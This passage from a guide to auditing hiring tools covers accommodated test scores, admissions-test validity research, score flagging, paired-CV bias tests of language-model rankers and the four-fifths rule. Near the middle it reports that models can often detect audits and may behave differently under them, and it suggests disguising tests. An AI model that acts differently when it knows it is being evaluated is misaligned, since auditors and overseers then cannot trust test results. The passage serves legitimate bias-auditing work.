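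The comparison has to be separate for each group. Suppose the agents score the answers that the insurer collected for its rescoring study:

| | Agents' average | Software's average | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with atypical speech | 65 | 54 | −11 | 0.55 |
| Others | 65 | 66 | +1 | 0.80 |

If one candidate in ten has atypical speech, the average difference among all candidates is

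0.1 × (−11) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.2

If a vendor reported only this average, its software would look almost perfect. The two columns on the right measure different faults. An 11-point shortfall with a high correlation would mean that the software puts people with atypical speech in a sensible order but scores them too low. A low correlation means that it often puts them in the wrong order, which adding points to everyone's score would not fix.

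Before blaming the software for the low correlation, the auditor should check how well the agents agreed with each other. If their scores for people with atypical speech correlated at only 0.60, the software would be doing nearly as well as a second agent. The agents may have had trouble understanding some answers. If so, they should score accurate transcripts.

The auditor can check whether the agents share the software's bias by having some of them score the recordings and others score transcripts of the same answers with the repetitions removed. If people with atypical speech are the only ones who score higher on the transcripts, the agents are probably penalizing how those people speak.

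### Predicting job performance

An employer uses a score to predict how well someone will do the job, so the most relevant question is whether a given score predicts the same performance with and without the accommodation. With data on people it has hired, the insurer could fit this equation:

performance = a + b·score + c·accommodated + d·(score × accommodated)

The variable "accommodated" is 1 for people who had the accommodation and 0 for everyone else. For people without the accommodation, the last two terms are zero, which leaves a straight line with intercept a and slope b. For people who had it, c moves the line up or down and d changes its slope.

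Suppose standard scorers follow the line 20 + 0.6·score and accommodated scorers follow 24 + 0.6·score, so that c is 4 and d is 0. For people who scored 60, the predictions are

20 + 0.6 × 60 = 56

24 + 0.6 × 60 = 60

The accommodated scores still understate performance by 4 points, perhaps because part of the barrier remains. Dividing by the slope converts this into points on the game:

4 / 0.6 = 6.7

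An accommodated candidate who scores 48.3 should therefore perform as well as a standard candidate who scores 55. With a pass mark of 55 for everyone, the insurer would reject accommodated candidates who are as good as some of the people it accepts.

A negative c would suggest the reverse. If extra time overcorrected by 6 points, as it did for the candidate who scored 66 when her reasoning was worth 60, c would be

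0.6 × (−6) = −3.6

If d isn't zero, c can be misleading on its own. Suppose the line for accommodated scorers were 41 + 0.2·score. Then c would be 21 and d would be −0.4. The enormous c is only the gap between the lines at a score of zero, which nobody gets. At the pass mark of 55, the gap is

21 − 0.4 × 55 = −1

The auditor should therefore report the gap at the pass mark. The main problem in this example is the flat slope, which means accommodated scores are weak predictors of who will do well.

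A small negative c can appear even when an accommodation is exactly right. Every score includes some luck, and when a group has a lower average, its members are more likely to have reached any particular high score with the help of luck. If the accommodated group's true average is 8 points lower and the game's reliability is 0.84, this effect alone would make c about

−0.6 × (1 − 0.84) / 0.84 × 8 = −0.9

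The auditor should subtract an estimate of this effect before concluding that an accommodation is too generous.

### Evidence from admissions tests

Most of the evidence comes from university admissions, because researchers can compare test scores with later grades. *The Predictive Validity of the Scholastic Aptitude Test for Disabled Students* (Braun, Kaplan and Ragosta, 1986) draws on first-year grades from 145 institutions. The sample included almost 1,000 disabled students who had taken the SAT with extra time and more than 650 who had taken it under standard conditions. Scores earned with extra time strongly tended to predict higher grades than the students went on to earn. This tendency was strongest for students with learning disabilities and did not appear for those with hearing impairments.

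Adding high school grades made the predictions accurate on average, but only because two errors cancelled out. The strongest third of students did worse than predicted and the weakest third did better. This pattern would appear as a negative d in the insurer's equation.

The National Research Council describes the wider research program that included this study. Some students had up to 12 hours for a test that normally took about three. Among those with learning disabilities, the overprediction grew with the amount of extra time, and the researchers concluded that very long limits had inflated the scores. That may be right, though the students given the most time may also have had the most severe difficulties in college.

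Ragosta, Braun and Kaplan (1991) later reported milder results in *Performance and Persistence*. They returned to the same institutions for students' overall college grades, which the SAT predicted rather accurately. It slightly overpredicted the grades of students with learning disabilities whether or not they had taken the test in a special session, so the accommodation can't be the whole explanation for the error.

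*Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with Learning Disabilities* (Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara, 2002, often cited as Cahalan and colleagues) examined students who had taken a newer version of the SAT with extra time. Their scores overpredicted first-year grades by 0.21 of a standard deviation for men but by only 0.02 for women. When the researchers combined SAT scores with high school grades, the predictions were accurate for men and too low for women. Accuracy thus depended on the group and on what else the college considered, so an insurer that combines its game with an interview score should test the combination.

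In *Effects of Test Accommodations* (2003), Sireci and colleagues call this credible evidence that extended-time scores are not, in general, comparable for students with learning disabilities. They add that many students in the study did better in college than their scores predicted.

Research on law school admissions suggests that the problem arises mainly with extra time. Thornton, Reese and Pashley (2002), in *Predictive Validity of Accommodated LSAT Scores*, used data from 168 law schools. Scores earned with extra time overpredicted first-year grades, while scores earned with other accommodations in the standard time were comparable to those earned without accommodations. This is a further reason for the insurer to fix its display before it experiments with time limits.

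Searcy and colleagues (2015) followed students who entered American medical schools between 2000 and 2004. Of these students, 449 had taken the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) with extra time and 76,262 with standard time.

| Outcome | Extra time | Standard time |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first licensing exam at the first attempt | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| Graduated within 4 years | 67.2% | 86.1% |
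| Graduated within 8 years | 88.4% | 96.5% |

The differences remained after the researchers controlled for MCAT scores and undergraduate grades. But the gap in graduation rates fell from 18.9 percentage points after four years to 8.1 after eight, which means many students who had needed extra time on the test graduated late rather than not at all. An employer would have to decide whether slower progress in the first year matters as much as failure.

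### When the measure of performance is at fault

Overprediction has at least two possible causes. The accommodation may have inflated the score, or something may have lowered the person's later performance. Gregg and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether the students in the SAT study had received accommodations in college. They argue that the only reliable test would follow students who had extra time both on the SAT and in their first-year courses, and that no one had carried it out.

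The medical study is disputed in the same way. Harrison, Pollock and Holmes (2022), in *Provision of Extended Assessment Time in Post-secondary Settings*, treat it as evidence that extra time weakened the MCAT's predictions, and write that the students continued to receive accommodations in medical school. *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* objects that the study had no data on accommodations in the licensing exams. A separate organization administers those exams, so students who had accommodations in medical school could still have lost them on the exams. Almost every school requires students to pass the exams, so that loss could lower both the pass rate and the graduation rate.

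A second predictor that the accommodation didn't affect can help separate the explanations. In the SAT research of the 1980s, students with learning disabilities did about as well in college as their high school grades predicted, which suggests that their test scores were inflated. Harrison and colleagues describe a 2017 law school study with a different result. Students who had extra time on the admissions test earned first-year grades almost half a standard deviation lower than others with equal scores, but their undergraduate grades also overpredicted their performance. Extra time on the admissions test can't explain the second finding, so either the students faced new obstacles in law school or they had received similar help as undergraduates.

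In hiring, the measure of performance is often a supervisor's rating, which adds another source of error. Suppose that accommodated scores really understate performance by 4 points, but supervisors rate employees who use screen readers 4 points too low. The estimate of c would be

4 − 4 = 0

The regression would make a biased test look fair. The insurer should therefore compare the ratings with something that depends less on a supervisor's impression, such as the share of an agent's decisions that are upheld when reviewed by someone who doesn't know who made them. It should also record whether each employee had the accommodations they needed at work during the period it is measuring. If the claims software didn't work with an agent's screen reader until March, her January figures reflect the software problem rather than her ability.

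A low correlation between test scores and a later outcome may mean that the outcome is hard to predict from any measure. The National Research Council notes that both admissions scores and earlier grades correlated less closely with later grades for disabled students than for others.

None of these studies shows that refusing extra time would have produced more accurate scores. Gregg and colleagues report that both sides in the dispute over the SAT agreed that extended time appeared to make scores more valid for students with learning disabilities.

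### The end of flagging

For years, testing organizations dealt with these doubts by flagging, or marking, scores earned under nonstandard conditions. Mark Breimhorst sued the Educational Testing Service after it flagged his score on a business school admissions test. In a 2001 settlement, the service agreed to stop flagging scores on its own tests and to help set up an expert panel on the SAT, which the College Board owns.

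The panel's majority, whose report Gregg and colleagues wrote, recommended that testers stop flagging scores earned with extended time. They argued that the flag effectively revealed a learning disability, discouraged students from asking for help, and was associated with lower admission rates. They also noted that the SAT overpredicted the grades of African-American men by 0.22 of a standard deviation, about as much as it did for men with learning disabilities, but nobody flagged African-American students' scores.

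The two sides disagreed mainly about who had the burden of proof. The 1999 *Standards* opposed flags when there was "credible evidence of score comparability". When there wasn't, it called for information about the change if the law permitted it. The majority acknowledged evidence both for and against comparability, but found no difference large enough to justify a flag. Critics thought the missing evidence was a reason to keep the flag. Carolina Journal reports that the panel's testing specialists answered "not sure" and "no" when asked whether the scores were comparable.

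In July 2002, the College Board announced that it would end flagging. At the time, about 2% of the 2 million students who took the SAT each year had accommodations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Extra Time Given for SAT Testing Will No Longer Be Noted* (2002). The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) continued to flag extra time until a 2014 settlement with California and the US Department of Justice. Dorf on Law's *The LSAC's Contempt for LSAT Takers with Disabilities* (2018) reports that LSAC also paid $7.73 million to more than 6,000 test-takers over its treatment of accommodation requests and flagged scores. By 2015, MCAT score reports no longer distinguished standard from nonstandard conditions, according to AAMC, which runs the test.

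Requests for accommodations on the law school test rose from 1,581 in 2012–13 to 3,789 in 2016–17, and approvals rose from 729 to 3,000, according to LSAC's *Accommodated Test-Taker Trends and Performance*. The increase fits the claim that flags had deterred people from applying for accommodations, but the settlement also changed how the council handled requests, so we can't isolate the effect of the flag from these figures.

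An employer has even less reason than a university to flag accommodated scores. A flag would hint at a disability, and a recruiter couldn't tell from it whether the score is too high or too low. The auditor needs to know who had which accommodation, but can keep that information in a file that recruiters can't open.

### Professional standards and small numbers

The 2014 *Standards* leave it to developers and employers to provide evidence that accommodated scores are comparable to ordinary ones. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) are the equivalent for hiring. SIOP revised them to be consistent with the 2014 *Standards*, and the American Psychological Association adopted them as an official statement. SIOP (2024) states that they also cover AI, machine learning and game-based tests, so a vendor can't claim that its technology is too new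 to be covered.

SIOP added guidelines for AI-based assessments in January 2023. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance services, summarizes the guidelines' main principles: scores should accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent on retesting, measure job-related characteristics, and be fair and unbiased. An auditor can check accommodated scores against each principle separately. But Gregg and colleagues found no accepted rule for how much prediction can differ before scores stop being comparable, so the insurer should decide how large a gap it would tolerate at the pass mark before looking at the data.

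Few vendors will have all this evidence. *Some Thoughts and Considerations on Accommodations in Testing*, an editorial in a psychological assessment journal, says that developers of psychological tests very rarely study accommodations. It suggests that they either test the likely accommodations themselves or give convincing reasons why existing research applies to their test. A small vendor can realistically take the second option if it explains why, for example, a study of schoolchildren reading on paper should apply to adults playing a game.

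Most employers can't fill the gap with their own hiring data. Suppose the insurer has performance figures for 200 agents who took the standard game and 10 who had an accommodation, and that performance typically varies by 8 points among people with the same score. The margin of error for c is roughly

1.96 × 8 × √(1/200 + 1/10) = 5.1

An estimate of 4 points would be compatible with no difference. Detecting a true difference of 4 points with 80% power would take about 38 accommodated agents, and estimating d would take many more. A vendor could pool data from several employers if they used the same version and settings and measured performance similarly.

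The insurer can get some of the same evidence without waiting to hire anyone. The National Research Council describes a study by Weston (2002) in which fourth-graders took two matched math tests, one of them read aloud, while their teachers separately rated their math ability. Weston expected the accommodated scores to agree better with the ratings, and found slight support for this. The insurer could ask the volunteers in its boost study to work through several closed claims with no time limit, using their own equipment. Experienced agents would then mark the decisions without knowing who made them. If the scores of volunteers with low vision match those marks more closely with the larger display than without it, the insurer has evidence that the change improved the measurement as well as the scores. The insurer could then use the marks in place of job performance in the regression to check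 whether the larger display still leaves their scores too low.

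## Testing whether a CV ranker penalises disclosed disability

The insurer can test its CV ranker by submitting two applications that match in every job-relevant respect, only one of which discloses a disability, and checking whether it ranks them differently. It can't offer an accommodation and compare score gains, because the ranker doesn't give candidates a test. Economists have long studied human employers with matched applications, sending them to real job advertisements and counting the replies. Software is much easier to test this way because an auditor can run hundreds of pairs without wasting a recruiter's time.

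### The first test of GPT-4

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) began the research on this question for disability in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They took the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and made six longer versions by adding a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organization. In each version, all four items mentioned the same condition, or disability in general. GPT-4 ranked each version against the original ten times, using a real advertisement for a student research job.

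All four additions were achievements, so the longer CV should have ranked first every time, but it did so in only 15 of 60 trials. The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by customizing GPT-4 with written instructions to avoid bias against disabled people and to follow principles of disability justice.

| Condition mentioned | Longer CV first, GPT-4 | Longer CV first, customized GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
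| Disability in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-4 might have marked down any CV with extra awards, so the researchers repeated the test with items unrelated to disability. The CV with the extra items ranked first in all 10 trials when the items named no group, in 7 of 10 when they mentioned Seattle, and in 6 of 10 when they mentioned athletics. The mention of disability therefore probably caused the earlier results, although OpenAI had updated GPT-4 between the two tests.

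The custom instructions reduced GPT-4's bias against disabled candidates overall, but not against those who disclosed depression. They may also have overcorrected, since they told GPT-4 to advocate for inclusive hiring. The experiment couldn't test for this because it never compared a disabled candidate with a better-qualified one.

Ten runs of one pair of CVs can't show how GPT-4 ranks disabled applicants in general. Even for that pair, five wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The study used one underlying CV, one job and one model, so it established that a penalty can occur but not how common or large it is.

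In one explanation of its rankings, GPT-4 said the autism CV showed less leadership experience, although that CV listed an extra leadership award. Such explanations can suggest what to test next, but *Can AI Judge You?* found that language models' decisions often don't match their stated reasons, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a stated reason caused the decision.

### Building the pairs

Anything that signals a disability on a CV tends to change something else as well. A disability award, for example, also adds to the candidate's achievements. The comparison CV should therefore contain something equivalent, such as an award unrelated to disability.

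| Signal | What the comparison CV should contain | What else could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Award | An equally prestigious award unrelated to disability | The disability award may suggest an interest in advocacy |
| Membership | A similar role in another association | One association may seem more relevant to the job |
| Employment gap explained by illness | The same gap with another explanation | Some explanations, such as study, may look like qualifications |
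| Direct statement | No statement, or a statement of having no disability | Few CVs mention having no disability |
| Accommodation request | A neutral request, such as for a different interview date | The request may suggest extra cost |

The auditor also needs to control the CVs' wording. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate salaries. The male versions received higher estimates, but they also had different descriptive words, such as "decisive" instead of "empathetic". Names, titles and pronouns accounted for at most about three fifths of the gap when the researchers varied them separately from the descriptive words. If the insurer's CV with the disclosure describes the candidate as "resilient" and the other uses "analytical", the auditor won't know whether the disability or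 the adjective caused any difference in ranking.

The choice of comparison matters most when candidates state directly whether they have a disability. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, had five models choose between three candidates with the same name, sex, race and stated qualifications. On a form, one candidate answered "yes" to a question about disability, one answered "no" and one declined to answer. Across 16 occupations, every model chose the candidate who answered "no" most often. Two models chose the one who declined more often than the one who answered "yes", while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. Comparing only "yes" with "no" would therefore mix a penalty for disability with a reward for denying it. The models were given no CVs and had to pick one candidate, which probably exaggerated the effect. An employer that collects such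 answers for diversity monitoring can avoid the problem by not passing them to the ranker.

The auditor should test each condition separately, because Glazko and colleagues' results differed so much between conditions. The insurer should use its own advertisement for claims agents and base CVs of varying quality. If every base CV is excellent, both versions will always advance and the test will miss a penalty that eliminates borderline candidates. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) also recommends including unqualified candidates, to find out whether disclosing a characteristic wrongly moves anyone up.

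Someone then has to check that the two CVs in each pair are equally good. Yashwant and colleagues do this by comparing the CVs' match scores, which are also used to rank the candidates. But if the ranker is biased, the scores will differ even when the qualifications are identical. It would be better to have experienced claims agents compare the CVs with the disability details hidden. *Can AI Judge You?* used 15 experts to review its job descriptions and paired CVs.

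The auditor should run each version of the CV several times, as with the interview transcripts, to measure how much the score varies at random. Five runs of 500 pairs produce 5,000 scores but only 500 independent comparisons.

### McNemar's test

Suppose the insurer tests 500 pairs and records whether each CV advances.

| | Disclosed CV advances | Disclosed CV rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Undisclosed CV advances** | 160 | 40 |
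| **Undisclosed CV rejected** | 20 | 280 |

In 440 pairs, the ranker made the same decision about both CVs, so those pairs provide no evidence about which version it treats better. McNemar's test uses only the 60 pairs in which the decisions differed. If disclosure made no difference, chance should split them about evenly. The test statistic is

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. A split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100 tests if disclosure had no effect.

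The auditor should also report the size of the penalty. Of the 500 CVs that didn't disclose a disability, 200 (40%) were selected, compared with 180 of the 500 (36%) that did. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3 points. The ratio of the selection rates, 0.9, would satisfy the four-fifths rule despite good evidence that disclosing a disability lowers a candidate's chances.

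If the 60 pairs had split 30 to 30, the statistic would be zero. The ranker's decisions about equally good candidates would still be inconsistent, but they would not systematically favor either version.

The formula becomes unreliable when few pairs get different decisions. When there are fewer than 25 such pairs, Yashwant and colleagues switch to an exact version of the test, which calculates the probability directly, as for coin tosses. Even a split of 8 to 2 has an exact p-value of 0.11. If decisions differ in 12% of pairs and the true split is two to one, the insurer needs about 570 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the penalty.

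Testing six conditions with three signals each would require 18 tests, enough to expect about one false alarm. Yashwant and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports as significant.

### When the audit creates the result

Several 2026 papers show that how an auditor presents CVs can matter as much as their content. None of them isolates the effect of disability, but their lessons apply to any paired test.

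*Can AI Judge You?* found that changing the order of two CVs significantly changed which one a model selected. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. An auditor should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

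Forcing a choice can also create a false disparity. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine models on CVs that hinted at different ethnic backgrounds. When a model had to choose between two CVs, it usually picked whichever came first, and the results suggested a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths mark. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal and the disparity disappeared. But a ranker that must put everyone in order has to break ties, and how it does so could deny a real candidate a place. The auditor therefore shouldn't rely only on a test that allows ties, but adding one can help explain a forced-choice result.

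Models can often detect audits, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that models recognized transparent ones nearly every time. Presenting two CVs side by side that are identical except for a disclosed disability is an obvious audit. The insurer can avoid this by placing one version among 99 ordinary CVs, recording whether it makes the shortlist, and then repeating the test with the other version in the same position.

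Keeping the other 99 CVs unchanged also avoids a flaw in Yashwant and colleagues' example. They ranked 100 base candidates for each of five jobs, then changed all 100 CVs in the same way and ranked the changed versions against each other. If a ranker deducted 5 points from every disabled candidate, all 100 would lose the same amount and their order would stay the same. Each shortlist also had ten places, so the number of candidates who joined it always equalled the number who left. McNemar's test compares those two numbers, so its statistic was always zero. Their separate measure of average score changes could detect a uniform deduction, but no version in the example changed disability alone.

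A similar comparison can help with individual decisions. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, replaces the details associated with a disadvantaged group, rescores the person and flags the case if the decision changes. In a test on US income data, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people whom those details had harmed, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership. When a rejected candidate's CV mentions a disability, the insurer could remove that detail, rescore the CV and ask a recruiter to review it if the new version passes. It would need to replace any award that reveals the disability with a comparable one that doesn't, or the candidate would lose credit for the achievement.

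### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) ran a much larger test than Glazko and colleagues did. They studied 29 language models and 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public data on education, experience and skills. Each candidate had eight versions of a CV, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or non-disabled. A standard block of text on the CV stated all three characteristics.

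Each model made 70,800 choices between two CVs. The CVs came from different candidates, so they differed in qualifications too, and McNemar's test does not apply. Wang and colleagues instead used a regression to estimate how much each qualification and characteristic changed the odds of selection. This design is less vulnerable to the problem that Chen and Xiao found, because the models usually had real differences to judge. The researchers also randomized the order of the CVs and found no significant effect of position on average.

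Twenty of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and human preferences. Employers would normally use such models. On average, these models selected disabled candidates about 6% less often than otherwise identical non-disabled candidates, a penalty roughly equal to losing half a year of education. They selected women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates.

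With a 6% penalty, a disabled candidate is chosen over an equally qualified candidate about 48.3% of the time. A test would need about 7,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference, so a test of 500 pairs could easily miss it. But a small penalty can matter more when few people advance. If CV scores follow a bell curve, deducting a twentieth of a standard deviation reduces a candidate's chance of reaching the top half by 4%, but their chance of reaching the top 1% by about 12%.

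The penalty ranged from about 4% in the occupations with the smallest share of disabled workers to about 9% in those with the largest. Between two candidates with no work experience, it was about 11%. Some models favored disabled candidates instead, so an employer can't infer from the average how its own ranker behaves. All 29 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and vendors have since adopted newer ones.

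Human employers appear to do much worse. Wang and colleagues cite Lippens and colleagues' meta-analysis of 169 experiments, in which disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. An American experiment by Ameri and colleagues found a gap of 26%. These figures are a good reason not to assume that replacing the software with recruiters would help disabled applicants. But the comparison between employers and models is rough, because employers could respond to both applicants or neither, while each model had to choose exactly one.

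### Why disability may differ from race and sex

Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with their earlier, pre-trained versions. The additional training increased the disability penalty by 152%, from about 3% to 8%, and made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large.

The pre-trained models gave little weight to anything on the CVs, so the 152% increase in the disability penalty started from a small base. Training increased the weight on each qualification by even more, 235% to 352%. According to the published coefficients, the penalty was equivalent to about 1.6 years of education before training and 0.9 years afterward. Training therefore widened the gap in selection rates but made disability matter less relative to qualifications.

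Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between groups mainly to training data. They examined the data for Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully open. In the safety portion, 4.6% of examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider for examples that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race.

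They also looked inside the model to see how changing a single label on a CV affected the model's decision. At the final stage of processing, training had shifted the effects of the female and Black labels toward selection and the effect of the disabled label slightly toward rejection. Averaged over all stages, training shifted the effects of all three labels toward selection, but the disabled label's effect shifted least.

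The researchers suggest several reasons why developers' data might neglect disability. US law banned employment discrimination by race and sex in 1964 but did not give disability comparable protection until the ADA in 1990, and there is less research on disability discrimination. Fairness by race and sex also usually means ignoring the characteristic, while fairness to disabled people can require an employer to do something differently. A model could learn to ignore race and sex without learning that disability may require accommodation.

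This account is plausible but unproven, because nobody has retrained Olmo with more material about disability to see whether the penalty shrinks. The safety examples make up only about 5% of the data from this stage of its training, and other developers don't publish their equivalent data. Wang and colleagues used one generic statement of disability, so their results can't explain why GPT-4 treated Glazko and colleagues' autism and blindness CVs so differently.

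### What paired tests miss

Many disabled candidates don't mention a disability on their CVs. Glazko and colleagues' original CV, which left out the disability-related items, was the kind a disabled person might send to avoid discrimination. A candidate who does this isn't penalised for disclosure but also gets no credit for the award or scholarship.

Leaving a disability off a CV may not protect candidates, because software can infer it from other details, as Sharma and Molamohammadi warn. Chen and Xiao tested whether models could infer ethnicity from CVs that contained no names and listed the same language. Every model identified the candidate's background from explicit descriptions of community activities. With subtle hints, the success rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. An auditor who tests only explicit statements of disability could therefore miss differences between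 rankers in how they treat subtler signs.

A paired test also misses any penalty that applies to both CVs. If both have a two-year gap, the ranker can mark both down heavily and still appear fair. This matters because the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege that the software used employment gaps as a proxy for disability. To test for this, the insurer needs three versions of each CV with the same total experience. Suppose they receive these average scores:

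| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No gap | 70 |
| Two-year gap explained by travel | 64 |
| Two-year gap explained by illness | 61 |

The gap in the CV lowers the score by 6 points, and mentioning illness lowers it by another 3. An ordinary disclosure test would detect only the 3-point drop. Neither test can show whether gaps predict poor performance in claims work, which might justify the 6-point penalty. Because the CVs are invented, the tests also can't show how many disabled applicants the ranker rejects, which requires data on real applicants.

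Equal treatment doesn't make a ranking accurate. A ranker that picked candidates at random would usually pass McNemar's test. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by creating pairs in which one candidate has every relevant qualification the other has, plus one to three more. With one extra qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 50% to 59%, mostly because it declined to choose. Across the models, accuracy averaged about 9 percentage points lower on real CVs.

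The insurer could add such pairs to its audit cheaply. But Castleman and colleagues treat passing them as necessary but not sufficient, because the test assumes that the job advertisement lists the right qualifications. If the insurer asks for a degree that makes no difference to claims work, a ranker could pass both this test and McNemar's and still rank the wrong candidates highest.

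## Checking outcomes when groups are small and disability is unrecorded

Unlike a paired CV test, a bias audit uses real applicants, dividing them into groups and comparing their selection rates. This works reasonably well for sex, because employers commonly record it and it gives two large groups. But employers generally may not ask about disability before making an offer, and many candidates don't volunteer it. Those who do are usually few, and a tool may help some of them and harm others.

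### The end of the federal self-identification form

Large federal contractors used to have better records than other employers. Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires contractors to take affirmative action to employ disabled people, and a 2013 rule required them to invite every applicant to say whether they had a disability. On Form CC-305, applicants could answer yes (now or in the past), no, or "I do not want to answer". Contractors also had to keep figures on disabled applicants and hires, and compare the share of disabled people in each part of their workforce with a goal of 7%.

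In July 2025 the Labor Department proposed dropping all three requirements. After receiving 651 comments, its Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) largely adopted the proposal in a final rule, *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026). The changes took effect on 21 September 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*. Contractors must still accommodate disabled applicants and may not discriminate against them.

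The Department reasoned that the ADA restricts the employer's act of asking, so an invitation is still an inquiry even if answering is voluntary. One commenter proposed collecting confidential, anonymous or aggregated answers after an offer. OFCCP replied that the ADA makes no exception for such collection, and that true anonymity is hard to ensure in a small pool of applicants. The Department was not persuaded by EEOC guidance, which takes a different view of invitations that section 503 requires, or by a federal appeals court's 2014 decision upholding the 2013 rule.

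The new rule doesn't forbid contractors from asking about disability if they believe they have a lawful basis, and the National Organization on Disability's *What Employers Need to Know* encourages them to keep collecting the data. But asking before an offer is now riskier, because ADA regulations give an employer a possible defense when another federal rule required its conduct, and section 503 rules no longer require this question. An employer may still ask after an offer if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Those answers are little use for auditing a screening tool, because they come only from people who passed the screening.

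The old form had serious limits too. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association that wanted to keep voluntary self-identification, pointed out that the form did not record which condition a person had, so a contractor couldn't use it to compare deaf applicants with dyslexic ones. One disabled commenter told the Department that many employees with non-obvious disabilities chose not to disclose them, partly because of stigma. Another commenter said people with visible disabilities often felt they had no real choice but to disclose. If both are right, the data overrepresented visible disabilities.

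### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test for a bias audit comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted jointly. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group:

ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio of less than 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

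The Guidelines cover discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. They expressly exclude employers' duties to disabled people under the Rehabilitation Act, and they predate the ADA by 12 years. An auditor who applies the 0.80 threshold to disability is using a rule of thumb from another area of law.

Even for race and sex, the rule is only a starting point. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group of applicants more than others. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, in which case the agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the same test elsewhere.

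The Guidelines also have a "bottom line" policy, under which the agencies usually don't examine each stage of a hiring process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. This policy works poorly for disability. The insurer's interview might favor blind candidates enough to offset its game's adverse effect on them, but a blind candidate who failed the game could still challenge it under the ADA. The auditor therefore needs selection rates for each tool as well as for the whole process.

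The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to federal agencies, concluded that they reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the 1964 law against employment discrimination by race, sex and other characteristics. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII. The Labor Department has since rescinded its copy of the Guidelines. The EEOC still had its own, but the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the agency planned to issue a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. The opinion doesn't change the ADA's rules on disability.

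### Eighty people out of 2,000

Suppose 2,000 applicants complete the insurer's screening. Eighty of them disclose a disability without being asked, either on their CVs or when they request an accommodation. Twenty of the 80 advance, compared with 600 of the other 1,920:

20 / 80 = 25%

600 / 1,920 = 31.25%

25 / 31.25 = 0.80

The insurer narrowly passes because the rule applies to ratios below 0.80. The ratio would have been 0.76 if one more of the 80 had failed and 0.84 if one more had advanced.

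The gap between the two rates is 6.25 percentage points. Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 80 + 0.3125 × 0.6875 / 1,920) = 0.097

or 9.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to 16. The data are compatible with a severe disadvantage for people who disclose a disability, and also with a slight advantage. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the group of 80, so data on more of the other applicants would barely reduce it.

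With a group this small, the four-fifths rule often gives the wrong answer. If people who disclosed a disability were as likely to be selected as everyone else, the ratio of their selection rate to everyone else's would still fall below 0.80 about 9% of the time. If their true selection rate were 70% of everyone else's, the ratio would still reach 0.80 about 29% of the time. The insurer would need about five hiring rounds of this size for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.25 percentage points, and its vendors would have to leave the tools unchanged throughout.

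More data wouldn't solve the problem of non-disclosure. Suppose 320 of the 1,920 other applicants also have a disability. If 80 of them advance, the true figures are 100 of 400 disabled applicants (25%) and 520 of 1,600 non-disabled applicants (32.5%):

25 / 32.5 = 0.77

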